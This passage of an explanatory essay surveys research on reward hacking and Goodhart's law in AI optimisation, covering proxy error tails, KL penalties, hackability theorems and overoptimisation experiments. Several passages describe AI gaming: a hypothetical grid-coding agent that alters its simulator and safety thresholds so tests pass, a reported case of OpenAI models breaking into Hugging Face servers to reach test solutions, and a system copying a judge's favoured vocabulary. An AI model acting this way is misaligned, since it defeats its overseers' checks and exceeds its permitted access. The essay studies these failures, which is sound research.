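A mild threshold removes nearly all the bad outputs. At a threshold of 101, however, good outputs need an error of at least 100 and bad ones an error of at least 102, which is almost as likely, so nearly equal numbers of each pass. If the errors were normal with the same variance, the average goal value would already be above 0.99 among the top 7 per cent of outputs and would keep approaching 1 as the threshold rose.

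Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the proxy's error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average goal value among accepted outputs returns to its starting value as the threshold rises.

Despite its name, this result is not contrary to the goal. The strictest selection is much worse than mild selection, but no worse than no selection. An independent error can never push average quality below its starting point, because a better output needs a smaller error to pass and so is at least as likely to pass as a worse one. The same reasoning applies to best-of-n. The designer has wasted the search and lost the benefit of a weaker one.

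### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

Developers often penalise KL divergence, hoping to keep a policy where the proxy is accurate. Kwa and colleagues proved that this can fail completely when the proxy scores are heavy-tailed. For any average proxy score, however high, there are policies that reach it with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

The proof constructs such policies by slightly increasing the probability of extreme scores. Suppose the starting policy exceeds a score of t with probability 1/t³, and the new policy does so with probability 10/t. Those outputs alone contribute at least 10 to the average score. With t = 1,000, they make up 1 per cent of all outputs, and the KL divergence is about 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000, they make up one output in 100,000, and the divergence is about 0.0003 nats. The penalty therefore shrinks as the exploit becomes more extreme. If the starting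 probability were e^−t, an exponential tail, the divergence would approach 10 nats as t grows.

In the second case, 99,999 of every 100,000 outputs are still typical of the starting policy, so the average goal value barely changes. This assumes that the remaining output does only moderate damage, which the theorem ensures by requiring the goal to be light-tailed. A system whose rare failures could be extremely harmful might do much worse.

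Kwa and colleagues show only that such policies exist, and whether training produces one depends on the training process. But they also prove that if the error and the goal are light-tailed and independent, and the goal has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the average goal without limit. One remedy is therefore to cap the reward. However, an agent that trades shares for a capped reward would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

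To see whether errors are heavy-tailed or light-tailed in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models on tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a language model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except in one ambiguous set. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best of these texts 1 per cent of the time would have moved about 13 nats from its starting point and raised its average reward by less than 0.03. The rewards therefore appear light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too, although no search could cover more than a tiny fraction of possible texts.

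### When the highest scores belong to bad outputs

The test results do not explain why Gao and colleagues found that strong optimisation against learned reward models reduced performance on the goal. Errors that are light-tailed and independent of the goal cannot cause this reduction. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors probably depend on the goal, with policies optimised for high error also producing features that people dislike.

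An example from Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, shows how little dependence is needed. A language model has three possible replies to a prompt:

| Reply | Starting probability | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy correctly ranks A above B, and these two make up 98 per cent of replies. Its correlation with quality is 0.88. But it gives the highest score to C, the worst reply, because a spurious feature raises C's score without improving its quality.

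Gans analyses training with a KL penalty, but the example is easy to extend to best-of-n. The search selects C if it appears even once among the n draws, which has probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. It selects B only if every draw is B, which has probability 0.49ⁿ, and otherwise it selects A. The average quality is therefore

0.4 + 0.5 × 0.98ⁿ − 0.3 × 0.49ⁿ

| n | A selected | B selected | C selected | Average quality |
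|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.743 |
| 4 | 86% | 6% | 8% | 0.844 |
| 19 | 68% | 0% | 32% | 0.741 |
| 100 | 13% | 0% | 87% | 0.466 |

Replacing B with A improves quality, but almost all of that gain comes in the first four or five draws. C is rare, so finding it takes longer, and it becomes more likely with each further draw. From n = 19 the average is below its starting value, so the designer would have done better to take the first reply. The example meets both of Laidlaw and colleagues' conditions for reward hacking. The KL divergence at n = 19 is only about 1.1 nats, far below the 10 or so that OpenAI reported before the decline in its own experiments.

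Training with a KL penalty β gives a similar curve. Average quality peaks at about 0.86 when β is near 0.035, and falls below its starting value once β is less than about 0.008. Gans derives a formula that explains why. The proxy in the example is 0.6 times the quality q plus 0.4 times the spurious feature s. The best policy under the penalty multiplies the starting share of replies at each level of quality by

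exp(0.6q/β) × [average of exp(0.4s/β) among replies of that quality]

and then rescales the shares to add up to 1. The first factor always favours better replies. If s is independent of quality, the second is the same at every level and disappears in the rescaling. If it is not, a small β makes the second factor depend almost entirely on the most overrated replies at each level, even when they are very rare.

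With a finite set of possible outputs, a strong enough search always ends at the one with the highest proxy score. The outcome is contrary to the goal if that output's quality is below the starting average. If C kept its proxy score but had a quality of 0.8, the search would still end at C, which would be worse than the best reply but better than the starting average of 0.751.

A proxy can have this fault even if it is right on average at every level of quality. Suppose the goal is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact for outputs above −1, but for worse outputs it has a normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Its overall correlation with the goal is 0.78. The goal averages about 1.5 among the top 3 per cent of proxy scores but about −1 among the top 0.06 per cent, because a very high score is more likely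 to come from a large error on a bad output than from an exceptional output. This adapts an example from Kwa and colleagues in which the error affects only outputs between −1 and 1. They say the average goal then tends to 0 as selection gets stronger. It should tend to 1, but their point stands that an unbiased proxy with light-tailed errors can stop selection from helping.

A designer who checks a random sample will probably miss a fault like this. A hundred random replies from Gans's model would include about two examples of C, and the proxy would agree well with human judgement on the rest. Checking the replies with the highest proxy scores would be more informative, because a stronger search will select more of them.

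### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant divide failures of this kind into four variants by what breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. The variants often occur together, but only some can leave the designer worse off than doing nothing.

The regressional variant is the model of independent normal error described above. It affects every inexact measure, and it makes results worse than the proxy predicts but not contrary to the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, and describes this variant as the easiest to beat because a Bayesian adjustment corrects for it.

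In the extremal variant, selection reaches a region where the proxy relates to the goal differently than usual. This can happen when the proxy is a formula that is accurate enough only in ordinary cases. Suppose the benefit of a dose x of a medicine is x − 0.1x². In trials with doses below 1, the benefit looks nearly proportional to the dose, so a designer might use the dose itself as the proxy. At a dose of 10 the benefit is zero, and at 20 it is −20. The world or the instrument can also change at the extreme, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. Both causes can produce outcomes contrary to the goal, and Gans's reply C arguably belongs here too. *Embedded Agency* compares the problem to extrapolating beyond one's data, and notes that the change can be hard to anticipate because it can be sharp.

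The causal variant arises when someone acts on the proxy and the action breaks its link to the goal. A teacher who alters pupils' grades raises the measure without teaching anything. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that has learned to favour long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no better. Wahi describes a change to a system's instructions that raised one measure of its explanations from 23 to 80 per cent by copying vocabulary that the automated judge scored highly. The system became no more precise at identifying defects. Such results don't advance the goal, but they work against it only if the action also does damage or displaces useful work. Manheim and Garrabrant note that a stronger intervention can be less effective than a milder one and still be no worse than not intervening.

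The adversarial variant involves another party with its own aims. In a possibly untrue story about colonial India, the authorities paid for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect the payment, and the number of cobras ended up higher than before. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were not capable enough to actively manipulate a proxy, and warned that their measurements might not apply to models that were. In 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's servers to reach a test's solutions, which suggests that models no longer have this limit.

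### Strong, weak and benign forms

Two papers classify the problem by outcome rather than cause, but they define "weak" and "strong" differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers. They call the effect weak if that correlation falls to about zero, and strong if it becomes negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi mainly use the goal's average value. In their benign form, the correlation disappears but the goal still rises to its maximum. In their weak form, the goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and in their strong form it falls to its minimum.

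| Goal | Error | Average goal as selection tightens | Term in 2024 | Term in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, independent | Keeps rising | Weak | Benign |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential, independent | Rises, then levels off | Weak | Weak |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law, independent | Rises, then returns to its starting value | Strong | Weak |
| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail, independent | Keeps rising | None | None |
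| Exponential | Power law, larger for worse outputs | Eventually falls to its minimum | – | Strong |

Here, a power law means that the chance of exceeding x falls as a fixed power of x, which makes the distribution heavy-tailed. In the second row, if the error averages 0.1, the goal rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and stays there.

The third row is strong in the older sense, but its outcome is not contrary, because the goal's value returns to its starting level. The newer strong form, however, implies a contrary outcome whenever the starting policy is better than the worst possible one. A contrary outcome can also count as weak. For example, if Gans's reply C had a quality of 0.65, a strong search would end below the starting average but above reply B, the worst of the three.

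How hard a designer can safely search depends heavily on how the goal and the errors are distributed. For a bounded goal and power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selection can become counterproductive when the fraction of outputs accepted falls below roughly √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the initial correlation between the proxy and the goal. By this estimate, a designer should accept at least about half of all outputs if the correlation is 0.9, and about a seventh if it is 0.99. Safely selecting the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. With independent normal errors, a correlation of only 0.71 was enough for best-of-1,000 to keep improving the goal in the first table. A correlation measured before optimisation is therefore little help in judging safety unless the designer also knows something about the largest errors.

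El-Mhamdi and Hoang also tried log-normal errors on a bounded goal. In their numerical results, the goal rose, fell and then rose again, though they warn that the calculation may be unreliable. The theorem of Kwa and colleagues covers this case and implies that the goal must eventually return to its starting average, even if it does rise a second time.

Heavy-tailed errors alone cannot push the goal below its starting average, so the cases in both papers where it falls that far depend on bad outputs having larger errors. In the last row of the table, very large errors are more likely when the goal value is low. In one version with an initial correlation of about 0.65, the goal averages 1 before selection and about 0.001 among the top one in 8,000 outputs. Majka and El-Mhamdi found that the goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, the reverse of the pattern with independent errors.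 El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that the average goal can fall without limit as selection tightens if the error's tail is heavier where the goal is lower. In their example, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, so checking its mean and variance would not reveal the problem.

These examples are constructed, and neither paper shows that real proxies have errors of this shape. However, El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a case in which one wrong constant produces a large error. A program recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards what they have already seen, and the proxy underestimates that drift. Across 100,000 randomly chosen settings of the program, the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The highest goal score was 56,539, but the setting with the highest proxy score got only 986 on the goal.

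## Conditions under which unlimited optimisation must do harm

Most examples in which strong optimisation of a proxy ruins the goal use errors that somebody chose to produce that result. A designer with a real proxy needs to know whether optimising it will also ruin the goal. Several theorems address this question using general assumptions about rewards and environments, but many of them compare the outcome only with the best attainable one. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that such theorems cannot distinguish beneficial outcomes from detrimental ones.

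### Proxies that could be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is safe no matter which path the optimiser takes. Let J₁(π) be the average total score of a policy π on the goal, and J₂(π) its average total score on the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if the agent has two policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

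A proxy reward is hackable with respect to the goal if switching from some policy π′ to another policy π raises the proxy score but lowers performance on the goal. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

In the paper's example, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is worth 1 to the household, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. This proxy is unhackable, because the robot can raise its proxy score only by cleaning more of the counted rooms, and each extra one gains the household at least as much as it could lose from a dirty kitchen. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, while the household prefers the two rooms.

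Even the proxy that counts two rooms becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans just the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the goal. A robot that tosses a coin, cleaning just the attic on heads and nothing on tails, averages 0.5 on both. The second robot therefore scores higher on the proxy, although it does half as much good on average.

Skalse and colleagues proved that nearly all proxy rewards are hackable, meaning that some change of policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true one. They call a reward trivial if it gives every policy the same score, and two rewards equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. In any finite environment where the agent may use any policy, including random ones, two non-trivial rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent. A non-trivial proxy that doesn't fully reproduce the goal's ranking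 of policies is therefore hackable.

The reason is that a policy's score is a weighted sum:

J(π) = sum over states s and actions a of reward(s, a) × visits(s, a)

Here, visits(s, a) is the average number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. Each reward is therefore an arrow in the space of visit counts, like the arrows f and g in Gibbons's model of bonuses. Unless the two arrows point in exactly the same direction, some small change of policy will raise the total for one reward and lower it for the other. The agent can make this change if its policy gives every action some chance, because such a policy can shift slightly in any direction the environment allows.

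The proof needs only one such policy and all sufficiently small changes to it, so limiting the agent to a smaller range of policies usually doesn't help. In *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, a plain-language summary of the paper, Skalse notes that the result still applies to policies that are nearly optimal or close to a given base policy. A KL penalty may therefore limit the damage from a faulty proxy, but it does not make the proxy unhackable.

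If the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, and their visit counts don't all lie on a single line, there is always a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable without being equivalent to the goal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added the condition about visit counts, which the original result lacked. It is needed because, along a line, two non-trivial rewards either agree about every pair of policies or disagree about every pair whose visit counts differ. Neither the correction nor the exception for finite lists matters much in practice. According to Skalse's summary, these safe proxies are essentially tiny adjustments of the true reward, so a designer would already need to know the goal almost exactly.

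*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also extends the main theorem to agents that have the right reward but wrongly predict the effects of their actions. If the agent can adjust its policy freely, two sets of predictions that rank policies differently will almost always put some pair of policies in opposite orders. A perfect reward would therefore not be enough to make planning safe.

### Why a hackable proxy may still do good

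A measure can be hackable without leading to harm when it is rewarded. Suppose that in Gibbons's model the goal has weights f = (1, 1) and the measure has weights g = (1, 0). A worker who did one more unit of the first task and two fewer of the second would raise the measure by 1 and lower the goal by 1, so the pair is hackable. But paying a bonus on the measure still raises the goal, because it gives the worker no reason to cut back on the second task. Any difference in direction between the two weight vectors makes the pair hackable, but a bonus does harm only if they point more than 90 degrees apart.

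Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict". It counts any disagreement between the two rewards, however small and however unlikely the optimiser is to encounter it. It also treats the two rewards symmetrically, although some disagreements are much less worrying than others. A robot learning to wash dishes could in theory score badly on its proxy by solving climate change instead, but it won't learn how to do that. A simple behaviour with a low proxy score and a high goal score is more worrying. An agent might learn it early in training, while people are still gaining confidence in the proxy, and then abandon it as optimisation continues.

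The definition also has no baseline, so both policies in a hackable pair may be far better than doing nothing, as they are for the robot that cleans the attic half the time. Skalse and colleagues write that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". Their theorem implies that these rewards are almost certainly hackable, but not that optimizing them is unsafe, because it shows only that some route from a better policy to a worse one exists. They acknowledge elsewhere that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

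### A goal with more parts than its proxy

Proving that harm is certain requires more assumptions about what the optimiser does. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) describes the world by L attributes, s₁ to s_L, such as the quality and variety of what a website recommends. The goal U(s) increases with every attribute. A shared limit, C(s) ≤ 0, prevents all the attributes from being high at once, and each attribute i has a floor bᵢ below which it cannot fall. The designer's proxy increases with each attribute it includes, but it leaves out at least one. The robot changes the world gradually until the proxy score approaches its highest possible value.

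Their first theorem says where this leads. If the world settles in a final state s*, then

s*ₖ = bₖ for every attribute k that the proxy leaves out

If one of these attributes were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. This would increase the proxy score, so the state would not be final.

This doesn't yet show that the final state is bad. Suppose there are four attributes, the goal is their sum, their squares sum to at most 100, and none can fall below 0. The proxy is the sum of the first two. The best possible state is (5, 5, 5, 5), worth 20. The robot ends at about (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), worth 14.1.

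The next table shows how the attributes change from a start at (3, 3, 6, 6), assuming the robot raises the two mentioned attributes together and lowers the other two only when the limit requires it.

| Each mentioned attribute | Each unmentioned attribute | Proxy | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 3.7 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

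The robot first uses up spare resources, then makes some worthwhile trades, and finally deprives the attributes that its proxy omits of resources. A unit of the limit adds about 0.5 to the goal when spent on an attribute near 1, but only about 0.07 when spent on one near 7, so the last trades lose much more than they gain. The final state is worth less than the starting state, so the outcome is contrary to the goal.

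Now suppose the world starts at (1, 1, 5, 5), which is worth 12. The robot finishes in the same place, but this time the designer is better off by 2.1. The proxy and the optimiser are the same as before, and the result is a shortfall rather than a harm only because the designer started with less.

### How far a neglected attribute can fall

The floor of 0 protects the designer in this example, because the two neglected attributes can lose only what they started with. To see what happens with lower floors, suppose that each unit an attribute falls below 0 frees one more unit of the limit. An attribute above 0 still uses up an amount of the limit equal to its square.

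| Floor for unmentioned attributes | Final proxy score | Final goal score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| −2 | 14.4 | 10.4 |
| −10 | 15.5 | −4.5 |
| −50 | 20 | −80 |

With a floor of −2, the designer is worse off from either starting point. Lower floors allow losses of any size in exchange for small gains on the proxy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the general condition. Consider all the states that are possible and worth at least u:

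{ s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u }

Suppose that this set is compact (closed and not stretching to infinity in any direction) for every u. Then for every incomplete proxy, every unmentioned attribute k and every score u, however low, there is a level B such that if bₖ < B, full optimisation brings the goal down to u or lower. Conversely, if the set isn't compact for some u, there is an incomplete proxy that the robot can push to its limit while the goal keeps returning to at least u.

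The proof extends the argument about final states. If the set of states worth at least u is compact, one of them has the highest proxy score in the set. Lowering an attribute the proxy omits from that state frees resources for one it includes, which raises the proxy score further. The highest proxy scores therefore lie outside the set, so a robot that keeps raising its score has to leave it. This works only if the omitted attribute can still fall, so the theorem requires its lower bound to be low enough.

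The condition on the set roughly means that any sufficiently extreme change makes the world impossible or undesirable. It typically holds when, as an attribute increases, each further unit adds less to the goal or requires giving up more of the other attributes. It fails if attributes always trade one for one and the goal is their sum, because the robot could then move 1,000 units from one attribute to another without changing the total.

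Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the proxy includes only revenue and quality. They use the same sum and the same limit on squares as the example above, and plot a goal that rises at first and later falls below its starting value. They say their example meets the second theorem's conditions, but the theorem requires that lowering an attribute always frees resources. Under a limit on squares, lowering an attribute below 0 uses resources instead. Optimising the proxy would therefore not push well-being below 0, so the loss would be bounded.

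### Optimisation without end

The most questionable assumption is that the robot never stops. In the table that starts from (3, 3, 6, 6), the goal doesn't fall below its starting value of 18 until the proxy reaches about 13.4, by which point the robot has made 90 per cent of its possible gain on the proxy. A designer who stopped it at any earlier point would have left the goal higher than it started.

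Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies, protecting the attributes the proxy leaves out and letting people revise the proxy as the world changes. Both avoid optimising a single proxy alone for ever. They present the harm theorem as a reason to design rewards interactively, not as a forecast of what every system will do. The theorem applies whichever optimisation method the robot uses, so a cleverer algorithm that drives the same proxy to its limit will cause the same harm.

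The model also requires a proxy that always increases with each attribute it includes, so the theorem does not apply to a reward that stops increasing once the floor is clean enough. The theorem also does not give a limit on how far a neglected attribute can fall, so the designer has to work that out. For the cleaning robot, the limit depends on how much dirt there is outside to fetch.

A similar model leads to a milder result. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang let an agent divide a fixed budget of effort among several aspects of quality, only some of which the evaluation covers. They prove that the agent puts too little effort into the uncovered aspects and falls short of the best attainable result. This shortfall is what they show to be inevitable when they call reward hacking inevitable in this model. But no aspect of quality can fall below the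 level that zero effort produces, so neglect can't destroy existing quality. The agent also still gives some weight to what the designer wants.

They add that an agent with many tools will be harder to evaluate, because each tool can interact with every other. If every tool and every pair of tools matters, there are 55 aspects of quality to check with 10 tools and 5,050 with 100. Unless spending on evaluation grows as quickly, the share of aspects it covers approaches zero. That makes neglect more likely, but quality would fall below its starting point only if there were something that neglect could damage.

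### Two uninformed agents

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the proxy omits an attribute. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues ask how much information a designer would have to give an agent for its reward to be safe. In their model, the designer fixes a proxy reward before the agent learns about its environment. This reward scores outcomes and ignores how the agent reaches them. The agent then learns everything about the environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

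They compare the result with two agents that have no information about the goal. One also has no information about the environment. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies on the floor, doing neither good nor harm. The best average goal score of any policy without this information is the contemporary value, V₀, which they treat as the designer's position before deploying any AI.

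The other agent understands the environment perfectly but maximises an arbitrary reward, such as an untrained network's response to camera images. To get the highest response, it might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. The primordial value, V̄, is the best average goal score from maximising such a reward. Marklund and colleagues expect V̄ to be much lower than V₀. They set a safety threshold, V†, between the two and count anything below it as a catastrophe.

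In this model, the danger comes from the agent's competence. Most ways a robot could move its joints leave it lying on the floor, so a randomly chosen policy usually leads to something ordinary. A very capable agent can choose among outcomes, and most of those it could bring about are not ordinary. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that runs the software for an energy grid. An agent acting at random would hardly ever write a change that the company accepted. A highly capable agent, rewarded for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests, might discover that most outages are protective shutdowns. It could then loosen the thresholds that trigger them and alter the simulator so that the tests still passed, risking a catastrophic blackout.

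*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, released eight months later, revised both reference points. Its baseline value is the goal score when no agent is deployed and people carry on as before, which is closer to the ordinary meaning of doing nothing than the score of an untrained network. The lower reference point, the orthogonal value, is the score of a simple course of events unrelated to what people want, such as one where each successive state of the world is drawn at random. That would usually be much worse than the baseline, because people have spent a long time improving the world and have evolved to suit it. The distance between the two values provides a scale for harm. A robot that knocks over a vase ends slightly below the baseline, which is detrimental but not catastrophic.

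### The information a safe reward must carry

Marklund and colleagues' main theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* sets a minimum on what the proxy has to convey about the true reward. If the agent's average goal score is at least V†, then under their assumptions

information ≥ (1/p) × KL( V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2 )

Information here means the mutual information between the proxy and the true reward, measured in bits. If the designer sends the agent a fixed-length message from which to construct its reward, the message must contain at least this many bits. The symbol σ̄ is the standard deviation of the goal score when an agent maximises the best uninformed reward. The KL term compares two biased coins that land heads with the probabilities shown. For each outcome, there is some chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments the agent might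 face. The attainability p is the highest of these averages.

The paper explains the formula with a simplified case in which every outcome is either safe (worth 1) or unsafe (worth 0). Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe, and the outcomes fall at random into a million groups. Only one group will be attainable, and the designer doesn't know which when writing the reward. The agent will choose the attainable outcome that the proxy ranks highest. For the designer to be reasonably confident of a safe result, the proxy must have a good chance of ranking a safe outcome first in nearly every group. With a threshold of 0.5, this takes an average of about 4 bits per group, or about 4 million bits in total.

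A hand-written reward of 1,000 lines with 50 characters each contains at most 400,000 bits, so it could not be safe in this example, which requires at least 4 million. Learning the reward from people's choices between two outcomes might work. Each choice carries at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 million choices, which would be expensive but possible to collect.

Marklund and colleagues argue that the figure for a real system would be impractically large. For the coding agent, an outcome is a record of all future prompts, data and test logs, and they suggest that describing just one might take terabytes. The designer would need a contingency plan covering millions or billions of outcomes, because any particular one is unlikely to be attainable. However, the formula depends on how much information it takes to pick out some safe outcome, not to describe one in full. If most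 details in the logs don't affect safety, the figure could be far smaller. In the simplified case it remains about 4 bits per group, however long each outcome's full description is. Nobody has measured either factor in the formula for a real system, so although the theorem identifies what makes a safe reward hard to specify, the difficulty in practice is unknown.

### Do lessons about one outcome apply to others?

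The bound assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad would tell us nothing about a blackout a minute later. This assumption is clearly false of human preferences, and it means the designer must provide information about each outcome separately.

Marklund and colleagues respond with a second theorem, in which outcomes form known clusters. All outcomes in a cluster have the same reward, and different clusters remain independent. The bound has the same form, except that p is now the chance that the agent can attain at least one outcome in the cluster. They argue that this chance may be no higher than before, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same circumstances. In the extreme case they consider, the outcomes in a cluster are either all attainable or all unattainable, so clustering doesn't reduce the bound.

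The size of the bound in the example comes mostly from that extreme case. Suppose instead that each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, independently of the rest, and that each cluster contains 10 million outcomes. The agent could then almost certainly reach some outcome in any given cluster, and the bound would shrink from 4 million bits to about 4. Real environments presumably lie between the two. Clusters are also unlikely to be independent, since someone who objects to blackouts probably objects to floods for some of the same reasons. Marklund and colleagues call their treatment of generalisation extreme and leave a fuller one to later work.

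### Designers who patch faults

A designer who discovers that the coding agent has altered its simulator can forbid such changes. Marklund and colleagues accept that people can usually fix a particular failure once they have identified it, and that no single bad outcome is inevitable, but they argue that there are too many possible failures to list and exclude in advance. Wang and Huang describe a similar pattern in language model training, where, when developers correct one kind of gaming, another tends to appear in something they weren't monitoring.

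This answer is convincing for a reward that nobody can change after deployment, which is what the theorem assumes. It is weaker if a designer can watch the agent and make corrections, because the designer then needs to deal only with the failures that occur and can learn from each one something about what the reward left out. Marklund and colleagues agree that updating the reward as the agent works should do better than fixing it at the start. Someone must still notice the problem and survive it to make the correction, which is the condition Wiener attached to his warning in 1960. The grid operator can restore a loosened threshold the day after the change, but this may be too late if there has already been a blackout.

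The theorem also assumes that the agent is still maximising its proxy when people use it. Developers often stop training early and then deploy a system with fixed parameters. Marklund and colleagues leave open the question of when such systems are safe.

### Goldilocks' law

If designers can't provide enough information to make unlimited optimisation safe, they might limit the optimisation instead. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a very poor proxy can then be useful. They start from P₀, an even mixture of the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the goal. The agent chooses a new mixture P that maximises

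λ × average proxy reward − KL(P ‖ P₀)

A larger λ means more optimisation pressure, as does a smaller β in the usual KL penalty, since λ = 1/β. The theorem, called Goldilocks' law, states that for any positive limit on information, however small, some proxy within that limit and some positive λ give an average goal score above V₀. The only condition is that the policies in P₀ sometimes differ in how good they really are, because otherwise the agent would have no better policies to select.

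The proof looks at what happens as λ increases slightly from zero. Policies with above-average proxy scores become a little more likely, and

change in the goal ≈ λ × covariance of proxy and goal under P₀

Marklund and colleagues construct a proxy by adding a lot of random noise to a small fraction of the true reward. Shrinking that fraction makes the proxy's information about the true reward as small as they like, but the covariance between the two stays positive on average, so the first small step of optimisation is an improvement.

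The formula also applies to proxies that weren't designed for a proof. A small amount of optimisation helps whenever the proxy and the goal are positively correlated under the starting policy. This correlation is the first condition in Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking. In Gans's example with three replies, the covariance is about 0.01. With β = 1, average quality rises from 0.743 to 0.753, even though unlimited optimisation would lower it to 0.4.

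Goldilocks' law guarantees that a suitable proxy exists, but a particular designer may not have one, and the gain may be tiny. The law also doesn't determine the right amount of optimisation pressure. Finding the point where quality peaks requires measuring the goal as well as the proxy, because the proxy score keeps rising even after quality starts to fall.

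## What experiments show as optimisation increases

Researchers who study overoptimisation optimise a proxy score and measure the goal with a second score that has no influence on the optimiser. In a simulator, they can write both scores themselves. With language models, the second score usually comes from a larger or more expensive model than the one that produces the proxy score.

### Nine proxies in four simulators

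In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt trained agents in four simulators: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game *Riverraid*. They wrote nine faulty proxies and scored every trained agent on a separate true reward. They increased optimisation pressure mainly by using larger neural networks. The largest had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the simulator.

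| Simulator | Fault in the proxy | Did larger agents do worse on the goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes, suddenly |
| COVID | Penalises harm to health too little | No |
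| COVID | Ignores political cost | Yes, suddenly |
| *Riverraid* | Penalises jerky movement too little | No |
| *Riverraid* | Penalises shooting | No |
| Insulin | Counts health risk instead of cost | Yes |

Agents rewarded for average speed controlled a few cars joining a busy main road from a slip road. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed traffic on the main road slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. Cars on the main road greatly outnumbered the stopped ones, so average speed rose, but the average commute got longer because some passengers were stuck.

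In four of the five harmful cases, behaviour changed abruptly at some network size, so the change was hard to predict from smaller agents. Pan and colleagues tried to detect it by comparing each agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. Each of their detectors scored below 60 per cent on at least one task, on a measure where guessing scores 50.

In *Riverraid*, by contrast, the true reward, which was the game's score, kept rising with network size even though the proxy penalised shooting. Points normally come largely from destroying enemies, but larger networks flew better, survived longer and earned points for passing checkpoints.

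The researchers built the faults into the proxies deliberately, so five harmful proxies out of nine is not an estimate of how often proxies fail. Whether a proxy does harm also depends on how optimisation is increased. Under-penalising jerky movement did no harm as networks grew, but when the researchers trained a *Riverraid* agent for longer on what appears to be the same proxy, the true reward rose and then fell. The insulin result depends on a debatable choice of goal. Larger networks reduced the patient's health risk, which many patients would call a success. The result counts as a failure only because the extra insulin, at $0.32 a unit, cost more than it saved in emergency visits at $1,350 each.

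### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues measured overoptimisation in language models. They could not afford enough human judgements, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, always preferring the output with the higher gold score. They trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked its proxy and gold scores.

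Two formulas fitted the gold score well. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and the starting score set to 0:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods. Roughly, α measures how much early optimisation helps, and β measures how quickly the proxy's faults undo the benefit. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right for very small d, because its slope grows without limit as d approaches zero.

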